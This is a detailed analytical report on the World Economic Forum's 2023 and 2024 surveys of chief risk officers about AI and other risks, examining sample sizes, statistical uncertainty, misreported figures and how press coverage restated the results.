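# The World Economic Forum's surveys of chief risk officers on AI risk, 2023 to 2025

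## Who was asked, how, and how often

The Chief Risk Officers Outlook is a short report from the World Economic Forum, the Geneva-based organisation that runs the annual Davos meeting. It sets out what a group of senior risk executives expect to go wrong in the world, and in their own organisations, over the following months. The first of its two editions, the World Economic Forum's *Chief Risk Officers Outlook* (2023), came out in July 2023 and was based on a survey from that June. The second, the World Economic Forum's *Chief Risk Officers Outlook* (2024), came out in October 2024 and was based on a survey from that May. Only the 2023 survey had questions about artificial intelligence. The Outlook's evidence on risk officers' opinions of AI therefore comes almost entirely from one round of questions, which about two dozen people answered roughly half a year after the release of ChatGPT.

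### The calendar

The Forum calls the Outlook a "mid-year" briefing, which refers to its timing rather than its frequency. Around the middle of the year, the Forum asks its risk officers about the rest of that year, and it publishes the results between the January issues of its much larger Global Risks Report. It labels the Outlook of 26 July 2023 the "first edition" and that of 14 October 2024 the "second edition", so no issue is missing between them. When the second edition appeared, eleven weeks remained of the period its respondents had tried to forecast.

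Web and news searches in December 2026 found no edition of the Outlook for 2025 or 2026. The World Economic Forum's *Chief Risk Officers Community* page describes the Outlook in the present tense, but the latest edition on an October 2026 copy of the page is from 2024. The Forum still publishes similar outlooks from other groups. Its *Chief Sustainability Officers Say Commercial Momentum Will Drive Climate Progress* (2026) introduced one from sustainability executives in September 2026, and Gibson (2026), in *Chief economists expect global economy to stabilise, but …*, reported on the Chief Economists' Outlook the same month. Atkinson (2025), in *From a risky to a resilient future*, describes a meeting of the risk officers' group in October 2025. It is unclear whether the series has ended or paused.

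### What a chief risk officer does

A chief risk officer is the executive responsible for identifying and managing the risks an organisation faces. Bahare Heywood, the first to hold the post at the law firm Clifford Chance, described the work in a World Economic Forum podcast about the first edition. Her team lists the internal and external risks to the firm and estimates how much damage each could do, how likely it is, and how quickly it would arrive. The firm's leaders then decide how much of each risk they are willing to carry, which is called their "risk appetite", and agree on an action plan for the rest. Not every organisation has a chief risk officer, and in Heywood's view the title matters less than having someone senior and independent who does the job.

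Her approach to AI follows the same routine. The direction of the technology seemed enormously uncertain to her, and she advised stepping back to work out how it affects one's own business. For a law firm, that meant separately considering at least two uses of AI, making internal processes more efficient and helping to give legal advice, and she saw serious risks in the second. She said other organisations would have to work this out for themselves.

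A risk officer's job differs from that of an AI researcher, who wants to know what a system can do and why it behaves as it does, and from that of a forecaster, who puts a probability on a dated event. A leak of client data through a chatbot belongs high on a risk officer's list even if the chatbot is mediocre. A laboratory result that alarms researchers may not make the list until a product, a customer or a new law makes it relevant to the firm. A risk officer's answers therefore deserve most weight on questions about her own organisation, such as its exposure, its plans and whether it will check its algorithms. On whether society can keep up with AI, she is an experienced generalist with no special evidence. The 2023 survey included both kinds of question, and their results are best read separately.

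### The community

All respondents come from the Chief Risk Officers Community, a group that the Forum convenes. The community is older than the Outlook, since the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* (2023), published that January, names it among the experts the Forum drew on. In its press release for the first Outlook, the World Economic Forum (2023) put the membership at 40 risk professionals from multinational companies in technology, financial services, healthcare, professional services and industrial manufacturing.

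The acknowledgements at the back of the 2023 edition list 36 members by name and employer, and they make a somewhat different picture. Fourteen worked in finance in the broad sense:

- banks such as UBS and Barclays
- the asset manager BlackRock and two Abu Dhabi state investors
- the payment companies Mastercard, PayPal and Western Union
- the insurers Zurich, Generali and Sompo, and the insurance broker Marsh McLennan

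Five came from consultancies, among them McKinsey and Deloitte, and one, Heywood, from a law firm. Nine came from industry, mostly from heavy industry and energy companies such as Vale, Holcim, Enel and Vattenfall, but also from Nestlé and Novartis. The remaining seven worked outside the private sector, at the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the European Commission, a US government development lender, the UN's refugee agency, the UN's children's fund, and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

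By the second edition the list had grown to 51 names, including one person who worked for the Forum. HSBC, Allianz, Volkswagen, Rio Tinto, Chanel, the World Trade Organization and the World Food Programme had joined. The community kept growing after the surveys stopped. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) lists 52 members in its acknowledgements, and the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) lists 77.

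No AI laboratory appears on any of the four lists. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta are all absent. The "technology" in the press release is hard to match with the names of 2023, unless it covers payment firms and the consultancy Accenture. The closest matches in 2024 were Celonis, a German software company, and e&, an Emirati telecoms group. The Indian IT companies Infosys and Wipro are on the list that the World Economic Forum printed in January 2026, long after the last survey. The respondents therefore came mostly from organisations that buy and use AI. This reduces one obvious conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because several of the consultancies sell advice on adopting AI. It also means that nobody in the group had inside knowledge of what the developers were about to release.

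The lists name members, but the Forum does not disclose which of them filled in the questionnaire. Of the 36 people on the 2023 list, 24 are also on the 2024 list, which dropped 12 names and added 27. If the lists are complete, the number of people who answered both surveys could be anywhere from zero to 21, and outsiders cannot narrow that range. A shift in the answers between the two years may come from risk officers who changed their minds or from different risk officers responding.

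### The questions

Three kinds of question produce nearly all the numbers that bear on AI or technology.

One asks for the level of volatility the respondent expects, worldwide, over the rest of the year, in each of five areas: relations between major economies, economic and financial conditions, politics within major economies, social stability, and technological developments. The answer is a step on a five-point scale, and each step has a gloss. In the 2023 wording they were:

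1. Highly stable: "negligible chance of serious, contagious crises"
2. Stable: "quick rebound from minor, isolated shocks"
3. Somewhat volatile: "pockets of persistent instability within regions or industries"
4. Volatile: "upheavals likely at a global scale"
5. Highly volatile: "catastrophic risks looming"

The Forum used the scale again in 2024 but changed its explanations of "somewhat volatile" and "volatile". "Technological developments" is the only item in either year's volatility question that covers AI, and it also covers every other technology. The question is about turbulence, which is a broader idea than danger, so someone who expected AI to advance very fast and do a great deal of good could reasonably choose "volatile".

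In another question, respondents see a list of external risks and choose up to five that are "highly likely to have a severe impact" on their organisation by the end of the year, six or seven months away. The 2023 list had 15 entries, and the Forum deliberately left off what it called "perma-risks", such as infectious disease and extreme weather. The 2024 list had 12. Neither list had a separate entry for AI. In 2023 it appeared only as an example in brackets, under activism and under job losses. A risk officer who considered AI the gravest threat to her company could not select it, and had to decide whether misinformation, crime or regulation came closest. AI's absence from the top risks is therefore not evidence that respondents were unconcerned about it.

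The Forum asked direct questions about AI only in 2023, when it had respondents rate statements on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The scale has no neutral midpoint, so respondents with no view had to lean one way or skip the statement. The Forum's figures for the share who "agree" combine all three levels of agreement, including "slightly agree". In 2024 the Forum used the same scale only for statements about the role of risk departments.

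Both reports also contain remarks from unnamed risk officers, and the Forum thanks the community for "community discussions" as well as for the survey. Each remark shows that one member held an opinion, but it can't be used to estimate what share of members agreed.

### How many answered

The Forum says in the first edition that figures are based on 24 responses unless otherwise stated. It often states a different number, sometimes incorrectly. With so few people, only certain percentages are possible, so the counts are easy to check. The results for technological volatility in 2023 were 25%, 21%, 50% and 4%, which correspond to 6, 5, 12 and 1 people out of 24. The note under the chart gives the number of responses as 21, which could not produce any of those percentages.

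| Question in the 2023 survey | Answers according to the Forum's note | Answers that fit the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility in five areas | 21 | 24 |
| Up to five severe risks | 22 | 22 |
| Effect of AI on the respondent's organisation | 21 | 21 |
| Pace of AI, a slowdown or pause, understanding of its risks | 21 | 23 |
| Faster regulation | 21 | 23 |
| Understanding of how AI rules will affect the organisation | 21 | 20 or 22 |
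| Plans for an AI audit | 19 | no exact percentage published |

These are probably errors in the footnotes, and they don't change any result by much. But a reader who wants to convert a percentage into a number of people should infer the number of respondents from the percentages, not the footnotes. For 2024, the Forum reports 21 respondents throughout, and the main results fit that number. The 96% who expected widespread volatility between major economies must be 20 of 21, which is 95%; the extra point probably comes from adding two rounded figures. Some of the regional results, such as 84% for the Middle East and North Africa, are impossible with 21 answers but fit 19.

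In 2023, 24 members answered, about two thirds of those on the community's membership list, or 60% of the 40 members given in the press release. By 2024 the community had grown, but 21 members answered, about two fifths of that year's list.

### What such numbers allow

With 24 respondents, each person accounts for a little over four percentage points, and with 21, nearly five. In the group of 24, two people changing their answers can move a result from 50% to 58%.

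The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval: the range of true shares that would be compatible with the result if the respondents were a random sample from some larger population. The "95%" describes the method. Over many random samples, about 95 in 100 of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true share. For a share *p* among *n* answers, one standard version, the Wilson interval, is

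(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

If 12 of 24 people say yes, the interval runs from about 31% to 69%, so the result is compatible with anywhere from about a third to two thirds of risk officers holding that position. Lopsided results are more informative. If all 23 respondents agree, the interval runs from about 86% to 100%, which supports a claim of a large majority, provided the sample is random.

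The Forum chose whom to bring into the community, and members chose whether to reply, so the sample was not random. Risk officers at a regional bank or a mid-sized manufacturer had no chance of being included. The interval does not account for this selection, so it understates the uncertainty about risk officers at large. The members most worried about AI may have been more likely to reply, or less likely because they were busier that June. Nothing in the reports shows which.

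If the survey is treated as a poll of the community alone, no assumption about randomness is needed. Suppose 12 of 24 respondents said yes and the community had 40 members. The true share would be 30% if the other 16 would all have said no, and 70% if they would all have said yes. This happens to be almost the same range as the 95% interval. For 2024, with 21 responses and 51 people on the list, a result of 10 in 21 could represent anything between 20% and 78% of the membership.

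More respondents would solve only part of this problem. The World Economic Forum says its yearly Global Risks Perception Survey, the basis of the Global Risks Report, had over 1,300 respondents for the 2026 edition. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. But the Forum reached these experts through its own networks too, and having 1,300 respondents instead of 24 does not reduce the bias in who gets asked.

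## The 2023 survey: what risk officers said about AI

The World Economic Forum devoted one of the two chapters of its first Outlook to AI. The chapter mixes survey results and remarks by unnamed risk officers with the Forum's own commentary, and some later accounts credited the officers with points that the Forum had made itself. The statements that respondents rated, with the number of people behind each percentage, were these:

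| Statement | Agreed | People | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is outpacing the management of its ethical and societal risks | 100% | 23 of 23 | 86% to 100% |
| Regulation and guardrails should come faster | 91% | 21 of 23 | 73% to 98% |
| The use of AI poses reputational risks to my organisation | over 75% | 16 to 19 | about 55% to 90% |
| I understand how AI rules will affect my organisation | 55% | 11 of 20 or 12 of 22 | about 34% to 74% |
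| My organisation plans an AI audit within six months | over half | at least 10 of 19 | 32% to 73% if 10 |
| Deployment of AI should slow or pause until its risks are better understood | 43% | 10 of 23 | 26% to 63% |

### Risk management falling behind

All 23 people who rated the statement agreed that the development and deployment of AI was outpacing the management of its potential ethical and societal risks. Nine people chose one of the three levels of agreement and seven chose each of the other two, so at least seven agreed only slightly.

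The statement is about risk management, which covers everything from a company's internal controls to government policy. The Forum did not ask the officers whether regulators in particular were too slow. It makes that argument itself, noting that lawmaking is slow and careful, and that AI systems had grown about 1,000 times larger in the five years since work began on what became the EU's AI Act. Broom (2023), in *AI*, an article for the Forum's website, changed the statement's meaning in a different way by reporting that all respondents agreed AI was outpacing "their ability to manage" the risks. The officers had rated a statement about economies and societies, and some of them may have thought their own organisations were coping.

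Unanimous agreement means less when a statement is hard to reject. All respondents also agreed that organisations should manage ethical and societal risks proactively, which few risk officers would deny. Their agreement on the AI statement is more informative, because respondents could have considered existing controls adequate, and none did. But it does not show how large the gap was or which risks were hardest to handle.

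Most respondents also said they understood the ethical and societal risks of AI. Some of their remarks seem to conflict with this. The World Economic Forum's *2023's top risks 6 months on* (2023) quotes one officer who thought the biggest risk was "the lack of understanding about the pace of change". Another feared that AI would "outpace society's ability to understand and respond constructively". Perhaps they trusted their own understanding more than other people's. The Forum did not test anyone's knowledge, so the result measures only how well respondents thought they understood the risks.

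### Reputation, operations and audits

More than 75% of respondents agreed that the use of AI posed reputational risks to their organisation. The World Economic Forum did not publish a chart or the number of answers for this result, but if between 21 and 24 people answered, 16 to 19 of them agreed. Reputational risk is the chance that an event damages the trust of customers, investors or the public. A company can face this risk even if it doesn't depend on AI, since one employee pasting client records into a chatbot may be enough to damage that trust.

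Risk officers could agree with the statement if they saw a reputational risk of any size. US-listed companies apply a much stricter test when they decide whether AI is a "material" risk, meaning one important enough to tell investors about. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 12% of S&P 500 companies disclosed such a risk in 2023.

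Respondents worried that people would deliberately misuse AI to spread disinformation, launch more sophisticated cyberattacks and try to steal sensitive data. One officer said that personal data in the wrong hands would "put people's lives in danger", which could be true for a member such as the UN's refugee agency. Respondents also mentioned unintended harms, including accidental sharing of personal data and bias in algorithmic decisions.

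The Forum itself added that nobody fully understands how AI models arrive at their outputs, which makes accidents more likely and harder to foresee. Drawing on a magazine article, it also said that generative AI might help someone develop biological or chemical weapons by collecting public but hard-to-find information. The survey does not show that risk officers shared this last concern.

There is less support for the idea that the risk officers saw AI as an operational threat. The Forum asked them to rate whether AI would have "a material impact" on their organisation's operational, business and financial models by the end of 2023. That impact could be positive. For example, a risk officer whose bank expected to halve the time it spends checking documents could have agreed for that reason alone. The chart's title refers to "business risks", and the instructions mentioned risks to organisations,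 so some respondents probably had harm in mind, but the answers don't distinguish them from those who expected savings.

According to the Forum, respondents expected slightly more impact on operations, business models and strategies than on financial models. Broom turned this into a list of the areas "most at risk from AI". Only 21 people answered, so a slight difference may reflect the answers of one or two. The deadline was also only half a year away, and the Forum reports one view that the short term might bring "limited change" and the longer term a "completely different perspective".

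More than half of those who answered said their organisation planned an AI audit within six months to check that the algorithms it used were safe, legal and ethical. Only 19 people answered, so "more than half" could be as few as ten. If it was ten, and the other five respondents had no such plans, the share of all respondents would be 42%. In its description, the Forum does not specify who would carry out the audits or what would happen to an algorithm that failed.

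One officer said, "My organization is not prioritizing this subject as a risk", and added that management was unlikely to support a change of direction. Broom's article refers to this single respondent as "some". The Forum attributes the low priority to organisations' lack of incentives to deal with harm that falls on outsiders. Risk officers saw a similar problem in the technology sector, where companies put far more into building AI than into managing its risks, and where "responsible AI" teams were among the first to lose their jobs when the sector cut back.

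### AI among the other risks

The 22 respondents who picked the most severe external risks to their organisations mostly chose economic and political ones:

| Risk | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomic conditions, such as growth and inflation | 86% | 19 |
| Prices or supply of key resources | 55% | 12 |
| Regulatory changes, compliance and enforcement | 50% | 11 |
| Armed conflict or use of weapons | 50% | 11 |
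| Elections and political regime change | 36% | 8 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 27% | 6 |
| Violence within states | 23% | 5 |
| Debt | 23% | 5 |
| Activism | 18% | 4 |
| Failure of critical infrastructure | 18% | 4 |
| Criminal activity, including cybercrime | 14% | 3 |
| Digital power concentration and inequality | 14% | 3 |
| Unemployment and job displacement | 5% | 1 |
| Scarcity of skilled workers | 5% | 1 |
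| Failure to resolve protracted conflicts | 5% | 1 |

AI had no entry of its own. Two entries mentioned it as an example, but only four people chose activism and only one chose job displacement. The person who chose job displacement may have been thinking of that entry's other two examples, an economic downturn and the shift away from fossil fuels.

The list did include two of the dangers that officers associated with AI. Six people chose disinformation and three chose crime, so at most nine of the 22 expected either to do severe damage by December, whether or not AI was involved. This is consistent with the widespread worry about reputation, because a respondent could agree that AI posed some risk to it and still think five other things were more likely to do her company serious damage within six months.

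Peter Giger, the chief risk officer of Zurich Insurance Group and one of the few named contributors, told the World Economic Forum that for many people AI was "not an immediate threat" and would not change life in the next few months, but that ignoring its longer-term implications would be a massive mistake. He thought that a narrow focus on the next six months, the period the Outlook's own questions focused on, distracted organisations from the big risks.

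Technology looked more prominent in the question about worldwide volatility, where 13 of 24 respondents expected technological upheavals on a global scale or worse and six expected stability. The World Economic Forum cites these figures at the start of its AI chapter, but the question covered all technology. On average, respondents expected more volatility in relations between major economies than in technology.

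### Wanting rules and fearing them

Of 23 respondents, 21 agreed that the introduction of "regulation and guardrails" should speed up. Yet 11 of 22 counted regulatory change among the risks most likely to hurt their organisation. At least eight of those 11 must also have wanted faster AI regulation, because at most three of the survey's 24 respondents did not endorse it (two disagreed and one skipped the statement).

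This is partly because "regulatory changes" was a very broad category, with industrial, trade, data and tax policies as its examples. Respondents who elaborated mentioned trade restrictions and climate rules as well as AI. It is unknown how many of the 11 were thinking of AI.

The two questions also had different subjects, since respondents rated faster regulation in the context of risks to economies and societies but chose severe risks with their own organisation in mind. A respondent could consistently think that a law would be good for society and expensive for their employer.

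Even for the employer, an early law may be better than a late one. Only 55% of respondents said they understood how existing and upcoming AI rules would affect their organisation, and waiting prolongs that uncertainty. The World Economic Forum notes that a company using generative AI could already unintentionally break laws on copyright, employment, competition, privacy or human rights. In the EU, data protection fines had reached a record €1.6 billion in the first half of 2023. With a clear law, a risk officer would at least know what to prepare for, and her competitors would have to follow it too.

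Risk officers who supported faster rules in general wouldn't necessarily welcome a specific law. Hurried rules can be vague or inconsistent between countries, and the Forum warned that sweeping, unaligned reforms in the US, China and the EU could be costly. The word "guardrails" also made agreement easier, because it can include voluntary standards. The Forum's 2024 survey reported that risk officers considered the EU's AI Act a short-term hindrance, though these officers were not necessarily the ones surveyed in 2023.

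### Whether to slow down or pause

The respondents were much more divided on whether to slow AI deployment. Ten of 23 (43%) agreed that it should slow or pause until the risks are better understood, and 13 (57%) disagreed. Respondents used all six points on the scale, and no more than six people chose any one point.

The World Economic Forum found it "striking" that almost half agreed, but it could have reported just as accurately that most did not. If two of the 13 opponents had changed their minds, a majority would have supported slowing down. The 95% interval of 26% to 63% includes both a clear minority and a clear majority. Because 17 of the community's 40 members did not rate the statement, support within the whole community could have been anywhere from 25% to 68%. The survey shows that the idea had real support among senior risk executives, but not which side was larger.

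The statement was also vague. It combined slowing down and pausing, so someone who wanted companies to spend a few more weeks on testing counted the same as someone who wanted a complete halt. It gave no time limit and no indication of who would decide when the risks were well enough understood.

A more serious problem is that, according to the chart, respondents rated a statement about the *deployment* of AI, but in the text beside it the Forum writes that 43% agreed with slowing or pausing its *development*. The Forum's press release repeats the claim. Deployment means putting a system to use, as when a bank gives its staff a chatbot or lets an algorithm assess loan applications, while development means designing and training the system. Thousands of organisations deploy AI, including the respondents' own employers, but only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and none of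 them was in the community.

The substitution matters because a pause on development was then the subject of a well-known public dispute. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The letter's page now lists over 31,000 signatures. The Forum says the survey result "echoes" such calls.

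The Future of Life Institute wanted nearly the reverse of the statement the risk officers rated. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the pause would not affect the use of systems already on the market and concerned "a very small pool of actors". Under the pause, companies could have kept installing GPT-4. Under the statement in the survey, they would have installed it more slowly or not at all, while the laboratories remained free to train its successor.

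A risk officer could consistently support either policy without the other. One might want her company to adopt new tools more slowly but consider a ban on training unworkable or bad for competition. Another might welcome a six-month halt at the laboratories but oppose limits on products her company already relied on. Support for a pause in development could therefore have been higher or lower than 43%.

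The Future of Life Institute's letter also urged developers to work with policymakers to "dramatically accelerate" the creation of systems for governing AI, including new regulators, audits and certification. The survey matches this part of the letter more closely, as 21 of the 23 risk officers agreed on the general need for speed.

### Press coverage

The World Economic Forum's press release of 27 July 2023 opened with geopolitical upheaval and mentioned AI only near the end. It said that the community had 40 members but not that only 24 had answered the survey, so many readers will have taken 40 for the number of respondents. The Daily Excelsior's *Macroeconomic, geopolitical conditions pose severe risks to organisations* (2023), a story from an Indian news agency, followed the release closely, including the 40 members and the pause in "development". CNBC Africa's *Macroeconomic and geopolitical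 conditions pose severe risks to organizations* (2023) reproduced the text of the release, and European Business Review reprinted Broom's article four days after the release.

Specialist publications varied more. FM Magazine's *Mid-year considerations* (2023), written for finance professionals, did state that there were 24 responses. But it also reported that respondents believed AI was outpacing regulatory bodies, and it kept the word "development" when describing the pause. The GRC Report's *World Economic Forum's Chief Risk Officers Outlook* (2023), on a trade site for risk and compliance staff, summarised the edition without mentioning AI. The omission was defensible because inflation and supply problems dominated the survey's list of severe risks.

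CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, was still citing the AI results in 2024, as background to a PwC survey on how companies assess AI risks. CFO Dive wrote in the present tense that advances in AI "outpace" efforts to contain the risks, and gave the July 2023 date one paragraph later. It also said that nine in ten risk officers favoured "stricter" regulation, although the statement they rated was about the speed of regulation, not its strictness.

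In September 2024 the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Only 58% of executives assessed business risks of AI* (2024) rearranged the same material for the society's accountant members. It moved the Forum's survey to the opening sentence but did not give the survey's date until the fifth paragraph. Neither article called the results new, but a reader who stopped early would have taken answers from June 2023 for current opinion. Both articles gave the size of PwC's sample, 1,001 executives, but not the size of the Forum's.

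## The 2024 survey: no questions on AI, and a claim of falling concern

The second Outlook's special chapter covered the role of risk departments, where the previous year's had covered AI. The Forum did not ask again about pausing AI, regulating it or the reputational risk of using it, so the 2024 survey cannot show whether risk officers had changed their minds on these questions.

The new chapter contains little to replace them. Of the 21 respondents, 20 agreed or strongly agreed that effective risk management gives an organisation a competitive edge, which is unsurprising since managing risk is their job. Ten agreed or strongly agreed that a risk department can block an innovation because of its risk assessment. This matters for AI because a risk officer without that power can warn that a chatbot is unsafe but can't stop its launch. However, the question was about the respondent's industry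 in general and didn't mention AI.

The World Economic Forum printed the same 21 percentages in two of the chapter's charts, one about how often risk departments inform strategic decisions and the other about which growth strategies organisations are exploring. One chart presumably shows the wrong data, so the chapter's only figure about technology, 76% for "new processes and technologies", may be wrong.

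### The claim that technology risk had declined

According to the executive summary, "organizational risk associated with technological developments has declined in severity since 2023". The evidence for this is the question about worldwide volatility, which measured neither the risk to organisations nor its severity.

The summary then mixes up the years. It says that 38% of risk officers considered technology a widespread concern "in 2023", and contrasts this with the 24% who expected stability for the rest of 2024. A reader could easily conclude that concern had fallen from 38% to 24%. Both figures come from the 2024 survey and describe different groups of respondents. Eight of the 21 respondents (38%) chose one of the top two steps on the scale, which the Forum calls "widespread volatility", eight chose the middle step, and five (24%) expected stability.

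The correct figure for 2023 is 54%, or 13 of 24 people. The share expecting widespread volatility in technology therefore did fall, by 16 percentage points, but with so few respondents a gap of that size could easily be chance. Suppose all 45 answers from the two years were cards, 21 of them marked "widespread volatility", and someone dealt them at random into one pile of 24 and another of 21. In about 37% of deals, the piles would differ by at least 16 points in one direction or the other. The usual approximate test gives a similar answer:

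*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)) = (0.542 − 0.381) / √(0.467 × 0.533 × (1/24 + 1/21)) ≈ 1.08

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares in the two years, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of respondents, and *p* is the share among all 45 answers. A *z* of 1.08 corresponds to a two-sided probability of about 28%, whereas researchers conventionally require less than 5% to rule out chance. The approximate 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 45 points to a rise of 13. If three of the people who chose the middle step in 2024 had chosen the next step up, the share would have been 52% and the decline would have almost disappeared.

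These calculations assume two separate random samples, which the Forum did not have.

The share expecting stability hardly changed, from six of 24 respondents (25%) to five of 21 (24%). The Forum treats it as a sign of optimism that more respondents expected stability in technology than in any other area, but that was also true in 2023.

The definition of "volatile" also changed. In 2023 it meant that upheavals were likely "at a global scale", and in 2024 "at a regional scale". The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, advises keeping a question's wording the same when measuring change over time. The new wording should have made "volatile" easier to choose, so it doesn't explain why fewer people chose it for technology. If respondents read the definitions closely, the change may have hidden a larger fall.

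The same change makes the report's main finding harder to interpret. The share expecting widespread volatility in relations between major economies rose from 71% (17 of 24) to 95% (20 of 21). Randomly shuffling the answers between the two surveys would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time, so this rise is better supported than the fall for technology. But some of those who expected volatility in the later survey may have expected only regional upheavals, which would not have fitted the 2023 definition.

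A larger survey from the same quarter gives no sign that risk managers had stopped worrying about AI. The research and advisory company Gartner (2024) asked 274 senior risk executives and managers about emerging risks, and AI-enhanced malicious attacks ranked first for the second quarter in a row. A year earlier, 66% of the 249 risk executives surveyed by Gartner (2023) named the mass availability of generative AI. It ranked second, one percentage point behind the failure of suppliers and other business partners. The two results concern different AI risks and don't measure a trend either, but they show that AI ranked near the top when it was on the list.

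### Cybercrime and the other severe risks

AI was not on the Forum's 2024 list of severe external risks, even as an example. The Forum had removed AI from the description of activism and merged job displacement into a broader entry on "human capital".

| Risk | 2023 (22 people) | 2024 (21 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomic conditions | 19 (86%) | 16 (76%) |
| Cyber risk and criminal activity (2023: criminal activity) | 3 (14%) | 15 (71%) |
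| Regulatory changes, compliance and enforcement | 11 (50%) | 14 (67%) |
| Elections and political regime change | 8 (36%) | 9 (43%) |
| Prices or supply of key resources | 12 (55%) | 8 (38%) |
| Human capital (2023: two separate entries) | 1 for each entry | 6 (29%) |
| Debt | 5 (23%) | 5 (24%) |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 6 (27%) | 4 (19%) |
| Violence within states | 5 (23%) | 3 (14%) |
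| Failure of critical infrastructure | 4 (18%) | 3 (14%) |
| Armed conflict or use of weapons | 11 (50%) | 3 (14%) |
| Activism | 4 (18%) | 3 (14%) |

The rise in the crime entry is far too large to be due to chance, since shuffling the answers would produce such a gap only about twice in 10,000 attempts. But the Forum had renamed the entry. In 2023 it was "criminal activity", with cybercrime as the second example in brackets, after money laundering. In 2024 "cyber risk" came first in the name. This made cyberattacks easier to spot, and respondents could also choose the entry with accidental IT failures in mind, which are cyber risks but not crimes.

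An annual survey of bank risk officers suggests that the new name accounts for much of the increase. The consultancy EY and the Institute of International Finance (IIF), an association of financial firms, ask them which risks will need the most attention over the next 12 months. The IIF's *Cybersecurity is the number one risk for global banks* (2023), published that January, already put cybersecurity at 72%. The IIF's *Cybersecurity remains number one risk for global banks* (2024), which covered 85 banks, put it at 73%, and EY (2025) reported 75% from 115 banks. Bankers have particular reasons to worry about hackers, and a risk that needs attention is not necessarily one likely to cause severe harm. Still, finance was the largest group in the Forum's community, so it would be strange if concern about cyberattacks rose fivefold among the Forum's respondents but barely changed among bank risk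 officers.

EY and the IIF have since changed their own wording. In EY's *Shifting priorities* (2026), 86% chose an option now called "cybersecurity/technology risk", and it is equally hard to say how much of that increase comes from the added word.

The Forum connects the crime result to AI by stating that generative AI has sped up the spread of extortion, espionage and cyberattacks because attackers need less technical skill. Its endnote for this point cites Brookings' *The implications of the AI boom for nonstate armed actors*, a commentary about groups such as terrorists and drug cartels, rather than the survey respondents. Brookings wrote that generative AI "can accelerate" these crimes, but the Forum wrote that it "has expedited" them. The respondents said they were concerned about more sophisticated technological disruption and whether their defences could withstand highly professional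 attacks. The Forum doesn't report how many of them had AI in mind.

A later survey supports the warning itself. In April and May 2026, Gartner (2026) surveyed 316 executives and risk managers, and the top emerging risk was the use of AI to discover cyber vulnerabilities.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) called the 71% figure "striking" but didn't mention that it represented 15 people, or that only 14% had chosen the corresponding entry under its old name.

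Respondents chose about the same number of risks each in both years, an average of 4.3 in 2023 and 4.2 in 2024, so when 12 more people chose the crime entry, which includes cyber risk, other entries lost votes. Armed conflict lost eight, although nearly all respondents expected turmoil between major economies. A risk can therefore fall in the ranking even if no one has become less worried about it.

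This is one reason not to read much into the fall in the misinformation figure from 27% to 19%. The other is that the fall amounts to two people, and a gap at least that large would appear in 72% of random shuffles. The fall also doesn't contradict the Forum's Global Risks Report, because the two cover different periods. In January 2024, the Global Risks Report warned that AI-generated content would manipulate individuals and damage economies over the following two years, a much longer period than the survey covered.

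The Forum reads too much into another small change. It calls the seven-point rise in the share choosing elections "a notable shift", but the rise amounted to one more person. It also reports that elections moved up from ninth place to fourth, but they were fifth in its 2023 results.

The Forum asked only about the rest of 2024, and this short time horizon may also have kept AI out of its results. EY's bank survey *Managing through persistent volatility*, published in February 2024, asked about two periods. For the next 12 months, 14% of bank risk officers put the use of machine learning and AI among the five issues that would need most of their attention. For emerging risks over the next five years, 38% named AI and machine learning, up from 13% in the previous survey.

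### Regulation and the EU's AI Act

Regulatory change was the third most common choice, at 67%, up from 50%. This increase could also be due to chance, since randomly shuffling the responses would produce a difference at least as large about 36% of the time. The option was as broad as before, and respondents who elaborated also mentioned tariffs and sanctions.

This time, according to the World Economic Forum, some chief risk officers named a specific AI law, the EU's AI Act, as a short-term regulatory "hindrance". They also said that complex new requirements, in areas from AI to sustainability reporting, were raising costs and dampening entrepreneurial enthusiasm. The Forum doesn't say how many of them made either point.

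The Act sorts AI systems by level of risk and imposes stricter duties on the riskier ones. The European Parliament had approved it when the risk officers answered in May 2024, but it did not enter into force until 1 August, according to an EY brochure (2025). The officers were describing a burden they expected or were preparing for, and had not yet seen the Act enforced.

The more detailed criticism in the same paragraph comes from *European AI Act* (2024), an article by the consultancy Roland Berger, rather than from the survey. The Forum writes that the Act is expected to raise initial costs, add administrative work, put European companies at a disadvantage and possibly restrict innovation. The article lists these four points as challenges for European companies that develop AI, whereas most of the Forum's respondents worked for organisations that use it.

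Roland Berger's separate list for users included challenges such as the cost of human oversight and of reporting serious incidents, and the possibility that suppliers would disable some features to comply. Roland Berger also named benefits, such as greater trust in AI products and less effort spent on finding reliable ones, and concluded that it was unclear whether the Act would help or harm the economy. The Forum left out the benefits and that conclusion.

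A quotation about regulation in the report has a similar problem. The Forum introduces it as something respondents "highlighted", but the endnote attributes it to an article about supply chain rules for consumer goods. Respondents may well have made the same point in their own words.

In 2023, 21 of 23 respondents wanted AI regulation to come faster. Risk officers may have liked the idea of regulation until they saw an actual law. In June 2023 they could endorse "guardrails" without knowing what these would require, but by May 2024 the Act's duties had been written down. Other businesses were sceptical too. In Deloitte Legal's *Deloitte Survey*, more than half of the companies expected regulation to restrict their opportunities for AI innovation, and less than a fifth expected it to improve them.

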